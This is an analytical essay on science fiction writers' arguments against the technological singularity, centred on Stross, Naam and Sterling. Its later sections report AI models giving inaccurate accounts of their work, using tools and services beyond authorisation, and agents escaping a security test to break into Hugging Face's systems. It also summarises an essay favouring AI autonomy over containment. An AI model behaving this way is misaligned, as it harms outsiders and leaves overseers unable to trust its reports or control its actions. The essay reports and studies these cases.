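# Science fiction writers' nonfiction arguments against the technological singularity

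## What the singularity thesis claims and which writers disputed it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence starts to drive technological progress, so that people can no longer foresee what comes next. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, named the idea in the 1980s, and other novelists soon took it up. Several of them have since argued in essays and talks that the singularity is not coming, or at least not soon. The best known are Bruce Sterling, Charles Stross, Ramez Naam and Ted Chiang. Vinge believed in the singularity, but he once examined how his prediction might fail.

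### Good's argument and Vinge's forecast

The core of the thesis is older than its name. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design even better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good remarked that hardly anyone outside science fiction had made this point. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century, and he guessed that it would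 contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

The argument leaves two questions open. The first is whether anyone can or will build the first machine. By Good's definition, that machine would outperform everyone at everything, including designing machines. The second is how much better each new machine would be. If each is only slightly cleverer than its designer, and the improvements keep shrinking, the process (now called recursive self-improvement) can continue forever and add up to very little. Stross mostly doubts that anyone will want to build the first machine, while Naam and Chiang focus more on what would happen after it was built.

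Vinge supplied dates and a reason for speed. His essay, which he wrote for a NASA symposium in March 1993 while teaching at San Diego State University, is the text that nearly all the later writers are answering. In its abstract Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, forecast the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", with the end of the human era shortly after. Further on he was more careful, because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had already been saying "thirty years" for thirty years. He would be surprised, he wrote, if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. (The thirty years ran out in 2023. The longer range is still open.)

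Vinge named four ways superhuman intelligence might arise: computers that become conscious, networks that become conscious together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depend largely on better hardware, and he based his predicted dates mainly on the steady growth of computing power. Most of the arguments against him concern conscious computers.

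Vinge expected each step to come faster than the last, based on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection solves problems slowly because it has to try every solution out in the world. People can try solutions in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that ran the same kind of mental simulation at much higher speed would have a comparable advantage over people. Because the machine would also make minds, the next mind ought to take less time to arrive than the last.

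Suppose the first superhuman machine takes two years to build its successor, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. An unlimited number of generations then fits into four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4). If every generation instead takes two years, progress continues at a steady pace and never runs away. Vinge's analogy is a decent reason to expect one big speed-up, when thinking moves from brains to machines, but a much weaker reason to expect the intervals between generations to keep shrinking after that.

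In slides for the Accelerating Change conference, Vinge (2005) used "singularity" to mean a place where some regularity breaks down and the rules change, which need not involve anything becoming infinite. The slides also distinguish between soft and hard takeoffs, as does the whole later debate. In a soft takeoff, the passage to vastly superhuman intelligence takes years, and people may disagree about when it began and ended. In a hard takeoff, it takes perhaps less than 100 hours, with no obvious warning. Later writers use the terms more loosely, generally counting anything from hours to months as hard and anything from years to decades as soft. Vinge thought a hard takeoff was plausible, even likely, and found it very difficult to be optimistic about one. His examples of a soft takeoff included Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*.

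A good argument against a hard takeoff may not apply to a soft one, so it matters which one a skeptic is disputing.

### Uploading, simulated worlds and Kurzweil

Two other ideas usually accompany the thesis, and Stross addresses both. The first is mind uploading, which the roboticist Hans Moravec did much to popularise. It means copying the structure of a person's brain into a computer so that the person's mind runs there, which would take a sufficiently detailed map of the brain and a fast enough computer. The owner of an uploaded mind could then back it up, duplicate it and speed it up as hardware improved. Speeding it up connects uploading to the singularity, because the result would be what Vinge called "weak superhumanity", a mind of human quality that merely thinks much faster, and nobody would have had to work out how to design a mind. A writer who shows that nobody will build a thinking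 machine from scratch therefore still has to address uploading.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the simulation argument in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* An ancestor simulation is a computer simulation of past people detailed enough that the simulated people are conscious. Bostrom argues that at least one of three things is true: humanity is very likely to die out before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, posthuman civilisations hardly ever run many simulations of their own history, or people alive now are almost certainly living in a simulation. So anyone who thinks there is a good chance that our posthuman descendants will run ancestor simulations can't easily deny being in one. The argument shares uploading's assumption that a conscious mind can run on a computer, but it doesn't require an intelligence explosion.

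Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, brought the singularity to a mass audience, and the word's meaning changed in the process. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* mentions the technological singularity in a single footnote, according to *Enthusiasts and Skeptics Debate Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a magazine article that also reports that he expected "20,000 years of progress" within the twenty-first century. In 2005 he used the word in the title of *The Singularity Is Near: When Humans Transcend Biology*. In Kurzweil's version, technology as a whole accelerates along a smooth exponential curve, and people take digital form and escape death. *Singular Simplicity* (2008), a hostile account of the idea by the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, described its promises as superintelligent conscious organisms, nanorobots that repair the body from inside the bloodstream, and direct communication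 between minds.

Kurzweil's smooth curve differs considerably from Vinge's singularity, which depended on superhuman intellect. Vinge had quoted a 1950s remark by the mathematician John von Neumann about ever faster progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, but set it aside because von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress. Kurzweil made acceleration central again. Naam described another change in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*. A decade earlier, he wrote, most definitions he saw involved a sudden runaway, but now people often meant only the creation of digital minds. He attributed this change largely to Kurzweil. Naam thought digital minds would be "a big deal" but wouldn't call their arrival a singularity.

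### The writers who objected

Sterling, a novelist and journalist who edited the cyberpunk anthology *Mirrorshades*, was the first of these writers to dispute the thesis. In June 2004 he gave a talk in San Francisco for the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. According to the foundation's summary in *The Singularity* (Sterling, 2004), he treated the idea both as a threat worth alviating and as a fantasy worth dismembering. In January 2013 he wrote a few scornful paragraphs for the website Edge (2013), which had asked what people should be worried about, and said the singularity was not one of those things.

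Vinge (2007) belongs among the doubters only because he tested his own forecast. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk in the same Long Now series, he sketched futures in which that forecast fails, but insisted that he still considered the singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe.

Stross, a British novelist, published "Three Arguments Against the Singularity" on his blog in June 2011, and Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) brought it to a wider readership. In December 2017 he gave a keynote at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Leipzig, and then published the text. *Dude, you broke the future!* (Stross, 2018) dismisses the singularity in a few paragraphs, then turns to corporations, which he regards as the artificial intelligences people already live with.

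Naam published his essay as a guest post on Stross's blog in February 2014, when he was teaching at Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded. He followed it with another essay on how fast a takeoff could go, and also posted an updated version of the first on his own website.

Ted Chiang, an American writer known for short stories, published "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter" in *The New Yorker* in March 2021. Chiang examines the assumptions behind the intelligence explosion and finds that the worry about it weakens on inspection, according to Olsen's summary in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*.

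Most of these writers had used the idea in their fiction. Vinge built his 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime* around it, and Stross wrote *Singularity Sky* and *Accelerando*. Naam's novels contain brain implants and uploaded minds, and Vinge listed Sterling's story "Maneki Neko" as an example of the internet coming alive. Chiang is a partial exception. He has written about artificial beings, but with more interest in how people ought to care for them than in runaway intelligence. This fiction doesn't make the writers' arguments right, but it does show that they had thought about the idea and could imagine it.

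Stross wrote his essay because readers of *Accelerando* kept emailing him on the assumption that he was "some kind of fire-breathing extropian zealot" (the extropians were a transhumanist movement with strong libertarian leanings). The short version of his reply was "Santa Claus doesn't exist." The economist Robin Hanson quoted both remarks in *Stross on Singularity*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias.

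### Cannot happen, will not happen soon, not worth planning on

Someone who doubts the singularity may mean that it cannot happen, that it will not happen soon, or that it is unwise to plan one's life around it, whatever the odds. Evidence that disproves one of these claims may not disprove the others.

Impossibility is much the hardest to defend. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, split Vinge's thesis into steps: people build computers of at least human intelligence within a century (A); those computers rapidly and repeatedly make themselves more intelligent (B); the world changes beyond recognition (C). Each step needs the one before, so

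$$p(C) = p(C|B)\,p(B|A)\,p(A).$$

Nielsen thought a reasonable person could put $p(A)$ and $p(B|A)$ anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, and $p(C|B)$ anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9. Multiplying the low ends gives 0.2 percent, and multiplying the high ends gives a little over 70 percent. The ranges are his own judgement, and the result depends almost entirely on them; one of his readers objected that the same method would give respectable odds to teacups in the sky. Still, under this equation, a writer who calls the singularity impossible has to put one of the factors at or very near zero, and then explain what knowledge of minds and machines justifies that.

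None of the writers quite argues that the singularity is impossible in principle. Stross says he cannot prove that there will be no hard takeoff, that uploading won't work, or that people aren't living in a simulation, because he would have to prove the impossibility of something very complicated that almost nobody has tried. Naam calls the hard takeoff "almost certainly wrong" but fully believes that people can build digital minds. Chiang comes closest, since the subtitle of his essay, which Locus' *Blinks* (2021) reproduces, states that the singularity "will probably never come". This is a hedged claim about what is possible in principle rather than about dates.

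The claim that the singularity will not happen soon is more common. Naam's summary is "not anytime soon". Sterling concluded in 2013 that "It's just not happening", citing the state of computing that year. Events can test claims like these, but Sterling could have been entirely right about 2013 without that being much of a guide to 2030.

Stross's position is less clear. One sentence of his 2011 essay rules out a hard takeoff, a slow one and "any kind of AI-mediated exponential outburst", with no time limit. His conclusion is milder. There he does not rule these things out, but thinks it unwise to live on the assumption that they will arrive within his lifetime, which meant the next few decades, since he was in his mid-forties. This combines a weak form of "not soon" with a piece of advice, and the advice is the part he defends.

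Even people who expect a singularity have reason to plan for a future without one. Vinge pointed out in 2007 that long-range plans are useless after a singularity, so they matter only if it doesn't happen. In *I am the very model of a Singularitarian*, a 2011 guest post on Stross's blog, the novelist Karl Schroeder warned more generally against a "default future", the one everybody assumes is coming, and preferred to prepare for several.

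Stross's advice is sensible for someone deciding whether to save for old age, but less obviously so for a government. Vinge had already supplied the reason in his 2005 slides, where he asked what people could do to make the bad versions less likely. If a hard takeoff would be a disaster and preparation might soften it, even a modest chance of one justifies some planning.

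## Stross's first argument: nobody wants a machine with motives of its own

Stross's case against superhuman AI is mostly about what people will choose to build. The people who pay for machines want work done, he argues, and a machine with a mind like a person's would be a bad way to get it. The argument takes up only a few paragraphs of his June 2011 essay, which CodeProject reproduces in full along with readers' comments. Laid out in order, it goes like this:

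1. The route to superhuman AI that Vinge described passes through human-equivalent AI, a machine with the general abilities of a person.
2. Human intelligence emerges from the human body, and it survived natural selection because it helped primates to survive.
3. What helps a primate survive is of little use to a machine, or to owners who want a return on the time and effort they put into it.
4. Builders will therefore leave out the parts of human nature that get in the way of work, such as the need for sleep, laziness, unstable moods and "motivations of its own".
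5. So human-equivalent AI is unlikely, and superhuman AI is unlikely with it.

Stross agrees that people want computers that understand ordinary language and can take a hint, but he doubts that they want computers that are conscious or have aims of their own. He illustrates this with a self-driving car that argues about where to go, a robot housekeeper that spends all its time in front of the television, and an abandoned software project that sues him for maintenance.

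Stross's argument is weakest where he infers that we will never reach human-equivalent AI because nobody wants a machine with human motives. A machine without laziness, moods or private aims wouldn't be much like a person, but it might still match a person at every kind of intellectual work. Stross uses "human-equivalent" to mean both having a human character and having human abilities. He is probably right that few people will pay for a machine with a human character, but superhuman AI can be developed without building one first. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, for example, didn't require it to want anything. Developing superhuman AI very likely does involve reaching human abilities first, but buyers want machines with those abilities.

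Stross could close this gap if ability and volition always came together, but he would then need builders to give up the ability to avoid the volition. That is a demanding assumption, since employers already pay for workers who argue, sleep and have plans of their own, because the work is worth it. If ability and volition can be separated, as Stross himself seems to think, builders can have the ability alone, and nothing in his argument stops them from pushing it past the human level.

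Robin Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that the essay was "strong on emotion, but weak on argument". Most thoughtful believers in the singularity, he wrote, would agree that people who wrote an AI by hand would make it solicitous and free of human failings. But he argued that listing the ways such machines differ from people is little help in predicting when they will arrive, how fast they will improve, how local that growth will be, or how fast the world economy will grow as a result. Hanson wasn't even sure that Stross disagreed much with the people he was mocking. One of Hanson's readers then quoted a comment in which Stross said, "I'm not convinced that the singularity isn't going to happen", and complained mainly about fans who pestered him to say when it would.

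Hanson was right that the list of missing traits can't be used to predict when human-equivalent AI will arrive. But he was a little unfair to treat it as irrelevant, because a technology that nobody pays to develop will tend to arrive late. Whether the argument is at all persuasive therefore depends on who would pay for human-equivalent AI, and why.

### Who would pay for it

Naam's 2014 version of the argument centred on money. He gave three obstacles to what he called sentient AI: nobody was sure how to build it, there was a "huge lack of incentive", and it would raise ethical problems. On the first, he noted that decades of AI theories had produced nothing resembling sentience. He thought his friend Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, had a promising approach, but given the field's record he wouldn't count on it until it worked.

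He also used Stross's example of a car with motives of its own, adding that it might ask for a raise or refuse to drive into certain neighbourhoods. He then cited Google Search, which he thought was almost certainly the most successful and profitable AI in the world. It used many AI techniques to rank documents, catch spam and match advertisements, but Google had built none of them with sentience in mind. He argued that a company that wanted sentience would have to pay for research that might take decades, with no cap on the cost, "for no obvious outcome".

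The cost matters because of an objection that readers raised straight away. In the comments that CodeProject reproduces, a reader signing as Simon wrote that he wouldn't want to rely on any argument that "nobody will want to build" something, particularly something that sounds "really cool". He said he could name half a dozen people, himself included, who would build such a machine tomorrow if they could, whatever the consequences. Another reader observed that people were already trying to, without any business reason.

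This is a good answer to Stross, since one determined builder is enough to make "nobody wants it" false. It is a weaker answer to Naam, because an enthusiast who can't fund decades of research won't be able to build a conscious machine, so only the wishes of people with very large budgets count.

Some ordinary buyers, though, may want a machine that does more than work. Another reader had argued that a full human-level mind would be useless in a sex robot. A reply that appears to be by Stross (the copy doesn't label the comments) disagreed, saying that such a machine would do much better if it could model its partner's inner states well enough to respond to desires the partner hadn't admitted. The reply added that an emotionally satisfying companion built this way would be one of the less explored threats to the survival of the species. Modelling a partner's feelings is different from having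 aims of one's own, but a person shopping for a companion may well prefer one that seems to have a will. Stross's case rests on people shopping for cars and housekeepers.

The novelist William Hertling (2014) replied to Naam the same month in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, offering only a "slight rebuttal". He compared the question to Drake's equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying probabilities that nobody knows precisely. One of the quantities that people in 2014 badly misjudged was the incentive to build general AI.

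Naam missed the possibility that work toward general ability might fund itself along the way. The systems that got there were language models, neural networks that developers train to predict text and usually train further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. A somewhat better language model is a somewhat better product, so no company had to spend decades on research before it had anything to sell. By November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were competing for business customers with each new release, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Companies could make a series of smaller investments, each leading to something they could sell, instead of taking on the uncapped research bill that Naam thought would deter everyone.

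Naam concluded in 2014 that the lack of incentives meant "very little strong AI work is happening". He used "strong AI" and "sentient AI" almost interchangeably. His statement may still be true if he meant sentience, but it is badly out of date if he meant general ability. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He left users to decide whether the model met the definition, and he was not a neutral judge of his own company's product. His remark is better evidence of what OpenAI was trying to build than of whether it had succeeded.

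### Ability without a body

Stross's second premise, that human intelligence grew out of human physiology, is sound as natural history, but other routes to the same abilities may not have to go the same way. Aircraft fly without flapping their wings, so the physiology of birds isn't evidence that flying machines are unlikely.

Some of Stross's readers assumed that a thinking machine would have to grow up. In the comments on CodeProject, one expected a newly switched-on mind to spend its first few months emitting white noise and trying to eat its left foot, like any baby, because learning to deal with the physical world is hard. Another asked who would spend between five and fifteen years "raising" a computer when better hardware would probably make it obsolete after five. These worries were reasonable for a machine that learns as a child does, but developers train a language model on a huge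 body of text and can then run as many copies as their computers can handle, without training each one separately.

Still, the body may have influenced the machine indirectly, through its training data. The people who wrote that text had bodies, and they wrote a great deal about hunger, jealousy, ambition and boredom. Human physiology may have been necessary to produce the training data but not for the machine that learned from it.

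Later in his argument, Stross says builders would "leave out" the annoying parts of human nature. He pictures a designer who starts with an empty machine and decides what to put in. But a developer who trains a network on human writing starts with a record of human motives, good and bad, and has to train the unwanted ones out. Schroeder wrote in August 2011 that mind is always embodied and that physical form ultimately determines values. If he is right, a machine without a body should have no drives like ours, as Stross would want. But it might still imitate the behaviour of creatures that have those drives, and people affected by that behaviour may be little better off because the machine lacks the drives themselves.

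Consciousness has turned out to matter less than either side expected. One of Stross's readers said the traditional objection to his argument would be that people want machines that can do things like understand language, take hints, drive a car or play chess, and that this requires consciousness and volition. The reader doubted it, because computers could already do half of those things. They can now more or less do the rest. People disagree about whether language models are conscious, and there is no accepted test, but developers made machines that take hints without having to settle the question.

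Stross was therefore right that useful machines needn't be designed to be conscious. This supports his forecast of what companies would sell but weakens his conclusion about superhuman AI. If a machine can have ordinary human abilities without an inner life, it is hard to see why it would need one to have greater abilities.

### Aims that no buyer ordered

Naam accepted that many people would want an AI secretary that could carry out complex instructions and deal with other people on its owner's behalf. He thought such a system could be "all artifice", with no sentience behind it. Companies now sell something close to this. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as moving from systems that answer questions toward agents that act across software, browsers and other tools.

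An agent gets its goal from its user, so it is not yet the argumentative car. But users rarely specify all the steps. An agent told to prepare a financial report has to work out which files to open, which tools to use and what to do when a password fails. Each of these is a small aim that the user didn't choose. In 2011 a reader of Stross's essay gave an extreme version of this, arguing that a clever machine would reason from its basic goals to instrumental ones, and that if its basic goals didn't include keeping people alive, it might use their atoms for something else. In both cases a machine with no motives of its own does something its owner never asked for.

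Training makes this harder to control. Hanson called the machines he and Stross were discussing "hand-coded", and someone who writes a program by hand can presumably leave out a bad habit. Developers don't write a language model's behaviour line by line. In reinforcement learning, they let the model attempt tasks, score the results, and adjust the network so that whatever led to a high score becomes more likely. If persistence raises the score, training strengthens it, possibly beyond the point at which a person would have stopped to ask permission, even if nobody wanted that result.

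OpenAI ran into a problem of this general kind in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests, the model gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what the user had authorised without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

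GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", in which an AI stops before finishing the job, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Stross had assumed that builders could leave out both laziness and private motives, as if they were separate parts. But Astra, while less lazy, was more inclined to use outside tools and services without permission. Jain said it was still difficult to balance keeping an agent within its limits with letting it push through obstacles.

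OpenAI didn't yet know what caused the overreach, so we can't say that fixing the laziness did. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company planned to look for the cause, keep the same underlying model for later versions, and use reinforcement learning to reward the behaviour it wanted. But diligence and overreach are clearly related, because an assistant that treats every obstacle as something to get around will sometimes get around one its owner put there on purpose.

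As far as the reports show, GPT-6.1 Astra went too far in carrying out the user's task. That is different from neglecting the housework to watch television, so it wasn't quite a machine with motives of its own. Stross could fairly say that he was arguing about private aims and that nobody has shown any. The model's inaccurate accounts of its work fit his argument less well, because an owner who can't rely on such accounts will find it hard to tell whether a machine is overdoing its task or doing something worse.

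The shelving also counts partly in Stross's favour. He expected buyers to reject machines that don't do as they are told, and OpenAI decided not to offer them one. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Bloomberg reported OpenAI's claim that the new model's slides, documents and spreadsheets followed the user's directions more closely. In its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI had rated that earlier model better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. These are OpenAI's assessments of its own products, but they suggest that commercial pressure for obedience has some effect.

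That pressure acts on what companies sell, though, and a company has to build a model before it can decide not to sell it. Digital Trends recounts that in 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test while trying to complete their assignment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No customer had asked for this, and customers could not have prevented it by choosing another product. Vinge's argument needs only one superhuman machine to exist, whether or not anyone sells it, so a forecast about the singularity also has to cover machines that stay in the laboratory.

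### Whether it would be murder to switch it off

Stross raised a second barrier in brackets, though he called its questions "huge show-stoppers". If human life is valuable because people are conscious and intelligent, anyone about to create a conscious program must first ask whether it will deserve rights. Would it be murder to shut it down? Would it be genocide to evolve software toward consciousness with genetic algorithms, which generate many variants of a program and discard most of them? He thought societies might restrict such research, as they restrict destructive research on human embryos, partly for fear that cruelty to programs could lead to cruelty to people.

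Naam applied the same argument to funding. He doubted that any investor or university would want to deal with a sentient program that might ask for privacy, freedom or the vote, and he expected questions about such rights to slow research "tremendously" if they ever came up.

The questions have come up, but no laboratory appears to have delayed a model for the model's own sake. The delays of 2026 came from worry about what the models might do to other people's computers. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems after a series of security incidents and resumed it with the models cut off from the internet. An unnamed source in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said the Hugging Face break-in had set off a broader shift in how laboratories thought about scaling up safely.

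The brake has been so weak because it works only when people believe that a program is conscious. Regulators can tell whether a scientist is experimenting on a human embryo, but they have no such way to tell whether a company is experimenting on a conscious program, and a company that doubts its program is conscious can carry on in good faith. One of Stross's readers pointed out that national rules would also leave gaps, because some countries and corporations might hold back from evolving intelligent software while others would find it acceptable.

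Stross's two barriers are also in tension. His first argument suggests that companies can get all the ability they want without consciousness, in which case the moral barrier can't slow them down. It would stop them only if consciousness were unavoidable, and then they may already have crossed that barrier without noticing.

*Consider granting AIs freedom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for AI rights on quite different grounds. It proposes giving AI agents the autonomy they ask for and eventually bringing them into the legal system, with rights to own themselves and make contracts, as an alternative to the usual plan of containing agents whose aims conflict with their makers'. Such rights would be a way of living with the kind of machine Stross thought nobody would build, one with aims of its own.

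### An AI whose self is its user

Stross suggested a way out of the moral problem. He credited the idea to Karl Schroeder and had also used it in his novel *Rule 34*. On this view, consciousness is a mechanism for modelling the internal states of a body, which for most people is their own. But some people with neurological damage project their sense of identity onto an external object, and others are convinced they are dead even though they know their body is alive. If what consciousness models can shift in this way, engineers might build an AI whose sense of self is centred on its user. It would experience the user's needs as its own and have no separate self to compete with them.

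Stross thought such a machine might harm its user by accident, but would be no more likely to do so on purpose than a person is to shoot himself in the head. He also thought it would be no more likely to try to raise its own intelligence than your right hand is to "grow a motorcycle" and ride away.

The first comparison is less reassuring than it sounds. Some people do shoot themselves, and many more overrule their own wishes for their own good. A dieter might put a lock on the biscuit cupboard, and a machine that treated its user's needs as its own might well do the same without asking. The risk to other people is a bigger problem. A machine that identifies entirely with one user has no built-in reason to spare anyone else, and two such machines with rival users would be as selfish as the users, or worse. In the Hugging Face incident, a small example of the general problem, agents harmed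 outsiders while working on the task they had been given.

A CodeProject reader also doubted that an AI's sense of self would stay where the engineers put it. Some biologists think that human self-awareness is a by-product of understanding other people, because a creature that can model another mind can use the same ability to model its own. An AI that understood its user very well might begin to understand itself. The reader admitted that this might not apply to a machine, since the mind it was modelling would be so unlike its own.

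Unlike a motorcycle or a hand, a machine that makes plans on its user's behalf could easily conclude that the user would be better off with a cleverer assistant. It could reach that conclusion without any ambition, or the user might simply ask for the upgrade.

Stross modeled the forecast at the end of his essay on Schroeder's machine. Instead of a singularity, he expected increasingly solicitous machines that respond to people's needs, with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain". This is an impressively good description of what companies would be selling fifteen years later. No company is selling a machine meant to take command. People give present assistants instructions in ordinary language, the assistants fill in what the instructions leave out, and their makers advertise how closely they follow directions.

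Stross was less convincing when he added that people would be in danger of disaster only if they had self-destructive impulses. OpenAI, which builds its models to serve, has since written, in a passage Engadget quotes, that the industry has not solved "alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. (Alignment means getting an AI's behaviour to match what its makers and users intend.) That can be a problem even if nobody at OpenAI is self-destructive.

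The forecast also doesn't exclude a singularity, although Stross offered it as the alternative to one. I. J. Good himself had hoped for a docile ultraintelligent machine. If its owner asks such a machine to design a better one, and it can, an intelligence explosion can begin without the machine wanting anything.

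## Sterling's argument: no definition, no backers and no symptoms

Bruce Sterling asked who would pay for a singularity years before Stross and Naam did. In his 2013 Edge essay, he answered that it "has no business model" and that "nobody who matters" wanted one. He also had two other reasons for doubt, and none of the three depends on the others. In his 2004 talk he blamed the idea of a runaway on a failure to define intelligence, and in 2013 he added that "All the symptoms are absent."

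Stewart Brand wrote up the talk within days in *Bruce Sterling* (Brand, 2004). He mixed quotations with paraphrase, so some of the phrasing may be his rather than Sterling's.

### Dividing by zero

Sterling complained that believers wave their hands around "this magic term 'intelligence'". If you don't define your terms, he said, it is "very easy to divide by zero and reach infinite exponential speed". He may have been thinking of the schoolroom proof that 1 = 2, which starts from a = b and uses correct algebra until it divides both sides by a − b. Because a − b is zero, that one unchecked step produces the absurd result.

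In some models of the singularity, the division by zero is literal. Suppose a machine's intelligence $I$ grows in proportion to its own square, because cleverer machines make bigger improvements and also make them sooner. Starting from $I_0$, with a constant $c$, intelligence at time $t$ is

$$I(t) = \frac{I_0}{1 - c\,I_0\,t}.$$

The denominator reaches zero at $t = 1/(cI_0)$, when intelligence becomes infinite. If growth is proportional to $I$ itself, the curve is an ordinary exponential and never becomes infinite in finite time. A post on Princeton's CITP blog rules out infinite growth and points out that exponential growth needn't be explosive either. A savings account that pays 1 percent interest grows exponentially but doesn't suddenly make its owner rich.

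The formula that applies depends on how one measures intelligence, and Sterling has a point here. Suppose four successive machines score 1, 2, 4 and 8 on some test. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, their scores are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the explosive growth becomes a straight line. Both scales rank the machines in the same order. Until someone ties the scores to something outside the test, such as how long a machine takes to finish a piece of research, the word "explosive" may describe only the scale.

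Still, a word can be useful without an exact definition. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* compares intelligence with strength. Mike Tyson is stronger than the blogger's grandmother, meaning only that he would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling and so on. These abilities tend to go together, so one word covers them. Good likewise defines an ultraintelligent machine by comparing it with people at every intellectual activity. His definition is enough to make sense of a machine cleverer than its designers, but we can't use it to predict how quickly the next one will arrive.

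Robin Hanson, who had found little argument in Stross's essay, offered his own in "The Betterness Explosion", a June 2011 post that appears in *Our Future*, a collection of his writing. He asks the reader to imagine that somebody discovers a basic theory of betterness and uses it to improve his health, wealth and work habits, and then to improve the theory itself. After several rounds he is so good at business, politics or war that he can take over the world, so it seems very important that he be nice. Nobody worries about this, Hanson argued, because there is no reason to think that there is a powerful general theory of betterness to find. He thought that people who fear an intelligence explosion use "intelligence" to mean little more than mental betterness. An intelligent person, company or nation has many useful abilities, and improving many of them at once is usually slow. He allowed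 an exception for removing a handicap, since a drugged person who sobers up gets better at nearly everything.

Hanson's argument is better than Sterling's because it gives a reason to expect slow progress. Sterling complains that intelligence is undefined, whereas Hanson defines it as a collection of abilities and infers that one machine is unlikely to overtake the whole world in days or weeks. In a later post, he compared the fear of such a machine to someone in the year 1000 hearing that "industry" is coming and picturing a blacksmith who forges one and waves it around the town square. Real industry needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places. Hanson thought intelligence similarly has "no one place to improve it". He did not dispute that machines would eventually outdo people or that the world as a whole would speed up.

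On Overcoming Bias, one reader called Sterling's comparison a strawman, since nothing makes both a better cup of tea and a better girlfriend, whereas some common mechanism might well support all kinds of intelligent behaviour. Another thought that a mind in a computer could improve without any theory by adding some neurons, testing whether it runs mazes better, and keeping the change if it does. A third objected that a machine can't easily tell whether a proposed successor is more intelligent and sane or more intelligent and insane, because it would have to judge a mind beyond its own. Good judgement is harder to test than maze-running, which has a clear finish, so the missing definition Sterling pointed to could become a practical problem for the machine too.

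Language models have since given the objectors some support. Training a bigger network takes data centres, chip factories and thousands of employees, which looks much more like Hanson's industry than his blacksmith. However, developers did find something close to one place to improve: the size of the network, together with the data and computation used to train it. Astral Codex Ten argues that this has been the most fruitful way to think about AI so far, and that people who think about it differently build worse machines.

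The laboratories now need the definition that Sterling found lacking. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a shared ceiling on how capable models may become. A ceiling needs a unit, and the people who want to limit machine intelligence haven't yet agreed on one. Pachocki's suggestions included perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), OpenAI reported about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on the logarithmic version of this scale, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Pachocki expected new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but said he didn't know what they would be. Exame also pointed out that laboratories use different data, and that training after the first stage can make a model more capable without changing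 its score.

### Who wants one

In 2004, Sterling thought the singularity already felt like a leftover from the dot-com bubble. A MetaFilter user, commenting that September in *One for the Copper Tops* (2004), took the main point of his talk to be that the theory assumes "a lot of people and institutions let a singularity happen". By 2013 Sterling was more definite about the lack of backers. Ray Kurzweil had just taken an engineering job at Google, and Sterling thought this showed how tame the idea had become, because Google was "a firmly commercial enterprise" and would never finance the end of the human era.

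The futurist George Dvorsky drew the opposite conclusion from Kurzweil's job at Google. In *Bruce Sterling Thinks Artificial Intelligence Has Jumped the Shark*, Dvorsky (2013) wrote that Google had hired Kurzweil to help build a rival to Siri, Apple's voice assistant. He cited an AI researcher's estimate that moving from keyword search to real question answering was worth about a trillion dollars. He also expected the Pentagon to want machines that think faster than people, and to refuse to let other countries get there first. Dvorsky quoted the journalist Kevin Drum, who was "genuinely stonkered" by Sterling's essay. Drum wrote that if true AI never came, it would be because it was technically out of reach, certainly not because nobody saw money in it.

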